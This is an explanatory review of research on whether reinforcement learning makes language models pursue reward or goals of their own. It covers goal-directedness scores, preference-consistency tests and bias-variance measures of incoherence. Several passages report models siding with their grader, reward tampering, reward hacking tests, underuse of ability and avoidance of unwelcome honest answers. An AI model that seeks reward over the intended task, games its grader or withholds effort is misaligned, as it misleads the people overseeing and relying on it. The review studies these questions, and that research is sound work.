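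Commenters raised other problems. One pointed out that the toy model ignores the effort that skills take. If an agent thinks about the grader and concludes only that it should do the task well, it still needs the local skill, and it would do better to put all its effort into that. Another distinguished planning ahead from treating the grading process as something to influence. An agent could learn to tamper with its reward through small, accidental successes, without planning to. The maximizer account requires planning, so even an agent on the reward-seeking side of the boundary might not fit it.

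### Diversity at fixed compute

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and published in December 2026, treats the question more formally. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to let researchers test claims about these pressures that they had mostly argued about in words. The team verified it empirically across reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. It predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

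The effect of adding environments depends on whether compute grows too. In the example above, local habits fell behind because 1,000 environments shared the same 10,000 updates. If a company multiplies both its environments and its updates by 100, each local habit still gets 1,000 updates, which may be enough to master its task. The general strategy also gets far more practice, so training could still favor it. If the company adds only compute, local habits get more time to catch up. "More reinforcement learning" could therefore favor either local habits or a general strategy, depending on whether the company adds environments, compute, or both.

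Direct tests of reward-seeking have so far produced conflicting results. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

### General strategies that aren't a single goal

The weakest step in the argument from variety is inferring that an agent pursues a goal because what it learned works in many environments. The commenter on *Physics of RL* mentioned above also observed that arithmetic probably carries over well to many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of reading error messages, checking one's work and breaking a problem into parts. Varied training would strengthen all of these skills for the reasons given above, and an agent could use them to pursue whatever goal its current prompt suggests.

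Varied tasks may also teach an agent when to use which strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning, found that training can teach a model to use different strategies from pretraining for different problems. Earlier studies had mostly described models settling on one strategy. In some cases, choosing better among existing strategies improved performance more than getting better at any of them. An agent like this would improve across the board while relying on a growing collection of methods, so general improvement doesn't require a single strategy, although this is evidence about methods rather than goals.

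When a goal does carry over to new settings, it may not be the one the designers rewarded. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features helped drive how the agents generalized. This fits the example of the agent that ran to the right, in that what stands out in training can matter as much as what is rewarded.

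The general strategy could also be doing what users and developers intend. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI tested whether good behavior spreads in this way. They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. For example, a model might have to admit uncertainty about a scientific result instead of overstating it. They mixed a small amount of this material into otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of training compute.

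The model with the extra material did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking that differed from the training conversations in subject and grading. Training on health conversations alone improved behavior outside health, and training with no health or science conversations still improved performance on health. The model was also less likely to behave badly when prompted to play a harmful character. Prompts asking for helpful health answers worked equally well on both models, so the model with the extra material hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions.

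The researchers also trained models to give bad medical advice. A model that had first been through the beneficial training held up somewhat better than the comparison model on health questions, and far better on tests of alignment outside health. This comparison is less informative because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might account for some of the difference.

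These results support the claim that what an agent learns in one setting can spread to many others. They also suggest that what spreads need not be a desire for reward or some goal of the agent's own. With the same compute, a small change in what the training rewarded changed behavior broadly. But this training rewarded good conduct directly, whereas ordinary outcome-based training rewards passing the tests, so we can't assume that good conduct would spread without the extra material.

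It is also unclear whether the model learned a general concern for people or separate habits, such as admitting doubt and accepting correction. A model that seeks reward could also get similar scores. *Physics of RL* notes, in a reply to a comment, that such a model might behave well in unfamiliar situations if it asked what a good grader would reward there.

Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. OpenAI didn't release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien wrote their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). They used it to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The main findings held up for this model. It improved in subjects left out of the training, did better on alignment benchmarks and became more resistant to harmful role-play prompts. Two other open models showed much weaker effects. Samyani and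 Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough, or that these newer models already behaved well, leaving little room to improve. Better training conversations should restore the effect if the data was at fault, but only harder tests could show whether training had changed models that already scored near the maximum.

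## Scoring how strongly behavior is directed at a goal

To find out whether training makes an agent pursue a goal more strongly, researchers need a score they can compare between checkpoints. The main difficulty is separating directedness from ability. An agent's success rate may rise after training because it applies more of its existing ability to the goal, or because it has become better at the task.

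### Predicting behavior from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict an agent's behavior if we assume that the agent is pursuing a particular goal instead of acting at random. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of goals as aids to prediction.

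To calculate it, we name a goal and write it as a utility function U. We then imagine an agent that pursues U imperfectly, choosing better actions with higher probability:

π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)).

Here s is the situation, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in it, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β sets how reliably the imagined agent picks the better ones. It acts at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large. The score uses whichever β best predicts the real agent:

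MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) – log(1/k))],

where k is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the real agent's decisions, and E is the average over what it actually does.

Suppose an agent makes one decision with four possible actions, and only one of them achieves the goal. It picks that action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an imagined agent with β = 4.6 has the same probabilities. The average log-probability of the real agent's choices is 0.97 × ln 0.97 + 0.03 × ln 0.01 = –0.17. Random guessing gives ln 0.25 = –1.39, so the score is 1.22 nats, which are units of information based on natural logarithms. A perfect agent would score 1.39. If the agent picks the goal action 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, it scores 0.45.

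We can't tell from the lower score whether the second agent cares less about the goal or is worse at finding the right action. The scores in the experiments, which used a small grid with a cliff along one edge, are ambiguous in the same way. A policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4, and one that acted at random half the time scored 0.20. Reinforcement learning that made an agent more accurate would therefore usually raise its score, even if nothing else about the agent changed.

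The score also depends on how hard the goal is, because success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit when many policies would succeed. On the same grid, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the target was a single square but 16.8 when any of three squares would do. MacDermott and colleagues also used an algorithm to find the goal that best fit the behavior, and the policy with three target squares then scored 33.6. It always headed for the nearest ones, so a goal that included only those squares fit its behavior better. Scores from two checkpoints are comparable only if both agents attempt the same tasks.

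The score also can't separate means from ends. If an agent's code affects its reward only through the test results, a theorem in the paper implies that the agent will look at least as directed at the test results as at the reward. A high score for passing tests therefore wouldn't show which of the two the agent wants. The score can't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it either, because an agent that does the opposite of what the goal requires can be just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative for worse-than-random performance would fix this.

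Because any behavior maximizes something, they also recommend defining goals over outcomes instead of over the agent's own actions. A language model's actions are the words it writes, so scoring it against its own text would reveal little. A researcher would have to use outcomes such as test results and run various imagined policies in the same environment, which could take a lot of computation. MacDermott and colleagues tested the score only on small grids, and nobody seems to have calculated it for a language model before and after reinforcement learning.

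Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask how we could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin, or a mouse's goal of eating cheese from the goal of not being hungry. They also describe two mice competing for the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which would make it hard to score teams of AI agents.

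A score describes how well a chosen model fits an agent, so a different choice of goals or actions can change it. But to study the effect of training, we only need to keep those choices the same for every checkpoint. If the score then rises, the named goal has become a better predictor of behavior, although a slightly different goal might predict it equally well.

### Comparing a policy with random ones

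*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a score that doesn't require naming a goal. It asks how much more likely a policy is to come from optimizing a random reward function than from choosing actions at random:

G(π) = P(π | optimal for a random reward function) / P(π | chosen at random).

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, A and B, and can stay or switch at each step. It has four fixed policies: settle in A, settle in B, stay wherever it is, or switch every time. If we choose a policy at random, each has a probability of 1/4. If we then give each room a random reward, the best policy is always to settle in the room with the higher reward. Settling in A is therefore optimal half the time, so its ratio is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. Switching every time is never optimal, so its ratio is 0.

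Larger environments have too many policies to count, so the post trains a classifier to estimate the probability p that a policy came from the optimized group. The training data contains equal numbers of optimized and random policies. The ratio is p / (1 – p), so if p is 90%, the ratio is 9.

The post treats a reward function as simple if it gives reward in only a few places. A related ratio compares policies optimized for these sparse rewards with policies optimized for rewards everywhere. An agent with sparse rewards has to plan further ahead to reach them, so the ratio is meant to identify policies that pursue a few distant goals.

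In randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Optimized policies did this less often and tended to keep more options open. This is consistent with earlier theoretical work on power-seeking, but it also means a classifier could do well by counting how often an agent stays in the same state.

That seems to be what happened when Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, moved to a simulated taxi game with 500 states. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on rewards everywhere, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. They then sabotaged policies trained on the ordinary game by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the sabotaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.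 When they changed every action but kept stationary taxis stationary, the ratings again stayed the same. They concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something like how often a taxi stayed put.

They also rated taxi policies after different amounts of reinforcement learning. After the first few episodes, the classifiers judged the policies to be more like those trained on rewards everywhere, no matter how long training lasted. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to tracking the ratio through training, but the sabotage test makes the flat result hard to interpret.

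For language models, Xu and Rivera used an analogy to sparse rewards. They trained copies of Meta's open model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token of a text, others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier then used the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, to sort copies trained on a second set of problems. It correctly ordered them by how sparse their training was. It also classed a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers as sparse with about 66% accuracy. None of this training was outcome-based reinforcement learning, and learning from one random token doesn't obviously give a model a goal.

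Xu and Rivera recognize that their approach also risks circularity. Their classifiers learn to spot the products of a certain kind of training, so a classifier that labels a language model as goal-directed may only have detected how a company trained the model, which we already knew. The ratio also doesn't separate directedness from ability. Xu and Rivera allow for policies that are only nearly optimal, but an agent that makes enough mistakes will still look random, even if it is strongly directed at a goal.

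### Measuring unused ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with ability directly. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model can therefore get a perfect score by doing as well as it can. The formula is

GD = (R_actual – R_random) / (R_full – R_random),

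where R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_full is the result we would expect if the model fully used its abilities.

To estimate R_full, the researchers split a task into subtasks and test the model on each one separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. The estimate goes like this:

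1. Ask the model to work out the height of a single block, and record how far off its answers are.
2. Take the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, and add one of these recorded errors to each.
3. Pick the two blocks that now appear tallest, and note the true height of the tower they would make.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose towers built at random average 15 cm, the simulation gives 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm. The model's score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Now suppose training makes the model better at measuring, which raises the simulated result to 17.4 cm, but its own towers average only 16.6 cm. Its score falls to 1.6 / 2.4 = 0.67. Training can thus improve performance while leaving a larger share of the model's ability unused.

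The other three tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model knew the heights and only had to name the best arrangement. In the next, it also had to build the towers while random changes to its actions and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interfered. The last task combined all this with measuring the blocks. The researchers ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

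They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell clearly short of using their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough to be due to chance. The largest shortfalls were in measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a suboptimal tower.

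The score clearly differed from performance. No model could build the two towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about as well within the larger task as when building was their only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect when building was their only task but no better than the others at the larger task.

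One alternative explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the same work themselves, so length wasn't the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of its estimated potential.

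The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This is some evidence that the score reflects a general property of a model, although all four tasks involved stacking blocks. The score measures how strongly a model's behavior is directed at the goal in the prompt, not at any other goals the model has. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short might take few measurements for that reason.

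The main weakness is the assumption that models do their best on the subtasks. If a model is equally careless when it measures one block and when it builds a tower, R_full will be too low and the model will appear fully directed. Conversely, a model that does its best on everything but is bad at organizing several steps would seem to lack effort. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right overall plan, which makes bad organization a less likely explanation in these simple tasks. But organizing the work may be the hardest part of a software project that lasts many hours.

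Nobody appears to have used this score to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues left the effects of further training to future work. They also tried reasoning models, but had to leave them out because the models often made up the environment's replies. The results therefore exclude the kind of model that outcome-based reinforcement learning had shaped most. Researchers could fill this gap by running the subtasks and the full tasks on a series of checkpoints and recalculating R_full for each.

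### What an agent believes about its surroundings

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about where things are. If you walk to a shop's old address, not knowing it has moved, your behavior is directed at the shop, but you would score low if your route were compared with the best one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this by reading an agent's beliefs from its activations.

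The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes one step at a time, with the whole map always visible. The maps ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to dense mazes. They restricted the study to fully visible maps because models struggled when part of the map was hidden. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, retraced its steps and headed into known dead ends, so the researchers could not have told whether a model lacked ability or goal-directedness.

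The agent mostly behaved as if it were trying to reach the goal. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest maps and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The agent was less reliable when the key had no use. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. When a map had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same maps without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games. If so, that association is the kind of habit the heuristic-policy account predicts.

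To read the agent's beliefs, the researchers trained probes, small networks that predict some fact from a larger network's activations. The probes took the activations and a square's coordinates and predicted whether the square held a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. They were right about 70% of the time. They were poor at finding walls, but they located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest maps.

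The researchers then treated the probe's output as the agent's own map of the maze and worked out the optimal moves on it. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on this decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real map, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. They infer that many apparent failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the 57.9% figure probably overstates the support for it. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open map, so some wrong moves would match the decoded map by chance. The agent's moves also fit the real map better than the decoded one at most sizes, so the probe must have missed or distorted some of the information the agent had. The researchers also tried counting a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded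 maps then explained more moves than the real map did, but a looser standard will always count more moves as correct.

The agent's moves matched its decoded map least in the densest mazes, where it chose an optimal move only 66.6% of the time and the map accounted for just 37.4% of its mistakes. The rest could reflect bad planning, errors by the probe or weak pursuit of the goal, and the study can't separate these. Allowing for the agent's false beliefs keeps the mistakes they cause from being counted as weak pursuit of the goal, but mistakes caused by bad planning can still be counted that way.

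The agent's internal map also changed as it reasoned about its next move. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterward. A second probe's accuracy at predicting the agent's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, but it became worse at predicting sequences of five or more moves. Someone who probed only the later activations might therefore conclude that the agent had no longer-range plan, even though traces of one were detectable before it reasoned.

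The researchers tested whether the agent uses the map that probes can read from its activations. They replaced some of the activations with those from a map where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, didn't change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the map or just before it gave its answer. The decoded map may therefore be a by-product of whatever guides the agent.

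Arghal and colleagues studied one finished model and left other training methods to future work, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning produced the map, the plans or the attraction to keys. Repeating the maze tests and probing on earlier checkpoints could show when each of these appeared. Each checkpoint would need new probes, because training can change how a network stores information. A probe trained on the finished model could fail on an earlier checkpoint even if the agent already had a map.

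## Whether a model's choices fit one set of preferences

Researchers usually score directedness against a named goal, such as the one in the prompt. To find out whether a model has preferences of its own, they ask it to choose between outcomes it hasn't been told to want, then check whether its choices fit a single ranking. A maximizer's choices would fit a single ranking, but so would those of many other agents.

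### From pairwise choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Their method, which later studies adapted, goes roughly like this:

1. Show the model two outcomes, A and B, and ask which it would prefer. Accept only a letter as the answer.
2. Ask repeatedly, and swap the order of the outcomes so that a bias toward one letter cancels out.
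3. Fit a utility to each outcome. The utility of outcome x is a bell curve with mean μ_x and variance σ_x², and the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ_x – μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.
4. Use the fitted utilities to predict choices between pairs that were not part of the fit.

Suppose the mean utilities of x, y and z are 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. If it chooses x over z only half the time while the other two rates stay at 84%, no set of utilities will fit its choices well.

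Another check is to look for cycles, in which the model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models. Cycles became rarer as capability rose, falling below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better, and the value that models placed on gambles came closer to the expected utility of the possible results. The largest models' answers were clearly not random, but avoiding cycles takes very little structure. For example, a model that always chose the outcome that came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle.

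The comparison also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. Mazeika and colleagues plotted consistency against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for chat models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several generations of Llama and Qwen. These models differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training, and they include no reasoning models like o1, which had far more outcome-based training. Larger models also had more similar preferences to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to pretraining on overlapping data. If that is right, much of the consistency may come from pretraining too.

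### Making an outcome better

A more demanding test is to improve one outcome and see whether the model chooses it more often. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders" from the statements in *Utility Engineering*. Each ladder has seven versions of a statement, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. For each ladder and comparison statement, a model passes if it never chooses a version less often than the one below it. If it chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48% of the time, it fails.

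Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and the best was 80.1%. Yet when models chose between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time. They could tell which version was better but didn't apply that ranking consistently when comparing those versions with something else.

The test is strict, because a curve fails if it has even one small dip. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of curves would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a statement's position on its ladder helped predict held-out choices. The models therefore seem to have real preferences, with frequent reversals between neighboring statements.

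More capable models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and even with reasoning switched on it scored slightly below Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Reasoning usually helped:

| Model | Pass rate, reasoning off | Pass rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
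| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The table gives an indirect reason to expect outcome-based training to make preferences more consistent, because this training teaches models to reason at length. But the table compares models with and without time to think, not before and after training.

Some of the gain may also come from flat curves. A model that rejects all seven versions every time passes the test, even though improving the outcome has no effect on its choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat curves. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate but reduced the share of curves with a statistically clear trend, from 77.2% to 66.3% in the largest model. Reasoning may therefore have made these models more decisive as well as more consistent.

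### Wording and answer order

If a model's ranking depends on how someone asks the question, it is weak evidence that the model has one set of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the questions, replaced the labels A and B with other pairs, and put the questions after long software logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the only models for which the paper shows these results.

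Answer order was more of a problem. When a choice was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they have to pick something. Their evidence is that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better. But a habit of favoring one letter would also matter most in close choices, and averaging would cancel it out too. Averaging also hides an inconsistency that could matter in practice, since an agent usually sees its options in only one order.

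Reasoning doesn't necessarily remove this bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had four small open models explain their reasoning before making economic choices. The bias toward one position grew in all four, and in one of them it also shifted to the other position. Ajayi and colleagues averaged over both orders, so their test would mostly miss such an effect.

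Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to forcing models to choose. They asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Some of the greater decisiveness of larger models, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign of completeness, may therefore exist only because the models had to choose.

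### Before and after training

Nobody seems to have published a forced-choice test of one model immediately before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. The closest comparison is in the ladder study, where GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of the time after pretraining alone, and the finished model passed 79.5% of the time without reasoning. Every later stage of training, including learning to follow instructions, could have contributed to that gap.

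It probably also exaggerates the change. Ajayi and colleagues scored the pretrained copy by the probabilities it assigned to each answer, and the finished model by the answers it gave. Probabilities vary smoothly, so they can show tiny dips that a count of 20 answers would miss. When the researchers measured how closely each curve followed a steady trend, the two models scored about the same (0.964 for the pretrained copy and 0.957 for the finished model, where 1 is a perfect fit).

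*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) provides indirect evidence, although it didn't test whether a model's preferences were consistent. It examined Tülu 3, an open model with saved checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Earlier training had given the model unintended habits. Later stages strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally didn't remove them. This is easier to explain on the heuristic-policy account, although a model with a general goal could also keep a few old habits.

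*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Berg and Kaiser altered the internal activations of the open model OLMo 2 32B to make an option register as good or bad. This hardly affected the pretrained model's choices. The effect emerged during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which isn't outcome-based reinforcement learning. A before-and-after test of outcome-based training would therefore need a checkpoint from just before that stage. Otherwise, changes from earlier training could be wrongly attributed to it.

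Even a clear increase in consistency wouldn't show that a model had acquired a goal. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained small models to make decisions using costs stated in the prompt. In one case, the model decides whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. Offering support is the better choice if the probability of dropping out is above 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%.

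Before training, the models often acted against their own stated probabilities, and changed those probabilities when penalties were introduced. Supervised training on worked answers made them substantially more consistent, including in subjects they hadn't trained on. They learned a procedure for acting on whatever priorities the prompt gave. Outcome-based training could teach the same skill, which would improve some measures of consistency without giving the model priorities of its own.

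### From answers to actions

A consistent set of answers matters more for safety if it predicts what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These questions were still hypothetical, so the result doesn't show whether the models would act on the same preferences.

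How well a model's general values match its choices in particular situations also depends heavily on whether it can give neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values twice for each model, once from direct comparisons and once from its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. When they forced a choice in both, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Allowing neutral answers in the direct comparisons raised it to about 0.7, presumably by filtering out weak preferences. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because few definite choices remained.

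In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had each of 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one it had chosen. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since companies train models to do tedious work.

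More capable models again produced fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer (correlation –0.67). Part of this trend came from the order of the options. A model that always picks the first option makes effectively random choices when researchers randomize the order, so it produces cycles 25% of the time. After excluding models with a strong position bias, the correlation was –0.60 for questions. For professional tasks, such as those of an accountant or an estate agent, it was only –0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reply that choices are inconsistent whatever causes the cycles. That is fair, but the trend for professional tasks may show only that stronger models are less influenced by the order of the options.

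The professional tasks are the closest these experiments come to agentic work, but the researchers cut off each response at 300 tokens to save money. The results therefore show which task a model would start, but not whether its preferences would influence hours of work on a task someone else assigned.

Models' stated preferences can also differ from their choices when they interact. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers about their priorities with their moves in three social dilemmas, games in which a player can gain at the expense of others. When not told to play a particular character, the models expressed more concern for other players and the environment than their moves reflected. Moves in one game helped predict moves in another, so the models' behavior was partly consistent in a way that didn't show up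 in their answers.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether preferences motivate effort. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94% of held-out choices. For a competition, the models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each pair of prompts differed only in what a sponsor would fund if the entry won. One prompt offered an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other offered one it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without seeing the prizes.

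The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Offering to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than offering nothing, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

The models weren't trying their hardest for either prize. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal to do well, the entry written with the appeal won 77% of the time. The models therefore don't fit the case of a maximizer that does equally good work for two good prizes because it tries its hardest for any prize it values at all.

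The models may not have believed that the prizes were real, but they did respond to some consequences, writing worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, so this could be a trained aversion to harmful requests rather than a judgment about the entry's consequences. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a related study by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

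## Whether repeated attempts fail in the same way

One way to look for an unintended goal is to give a model the same task many times and compare its failures. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, while an unreliable agent should fail in different ways.

Sohl-Dickstein framed the question this way in a footnote to the 2023 essay that reported the survey on intelligence and coherence. The essay proposed a "hot mess theory" that agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. If so, a highly capable AI that fails to do what we want will mostly act unpredictably rather than pursue some other goal. Another footnote gives a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning would prevent this. The algorithms usually learn from attempts by older versions of the policy and often train several interacting models at once, so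 training usually optimizes no single fixed objective. The point about interacting models applies less to group relative policy optimization, which doesn't need a second model to estimate the value of attempts.

The survey was only a pilot, with 14 volunteers who all knew Sohl-Dickstein. Commenters in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, pointed out that the survey measured opinions about coherence. One suspected that raters call a thing coherent when a simple description fits it, so an oak tree rates highly even though it would never pull a lever to get water. The same commenter noticed a selection effect among the organizations. An organization can become well known by being clever or well coordinated, so the two qualities may seem opposed on a list of well-known organizations even if they are unrelated in general.

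Sohl-Dickstein had called for objective measures to replace the raters' judgments, and later co-authored *The Hot Mess of AI*, which developed such a measure for AI models.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

The measure that Hägele and colleagues used comes from a standard result in statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias is the distance between the average of many attempts and the correct result. Variance is how widely the attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is 0 if every attempt makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if the attempts scatter around the correct result.

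Suppose a question has four options, and we write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong option 10% of the time has an average answer of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The model's squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. The average squared distance between its individual answers and their average is 1 − (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 0.48. The total error is therefore 0.60, and error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

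The same calculation for other patterns of answers gives:

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, 10% on each wrong option | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 97% right, 1% on each wrong option | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 97% right, 3% on one wrong option | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 25% on every option | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
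| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

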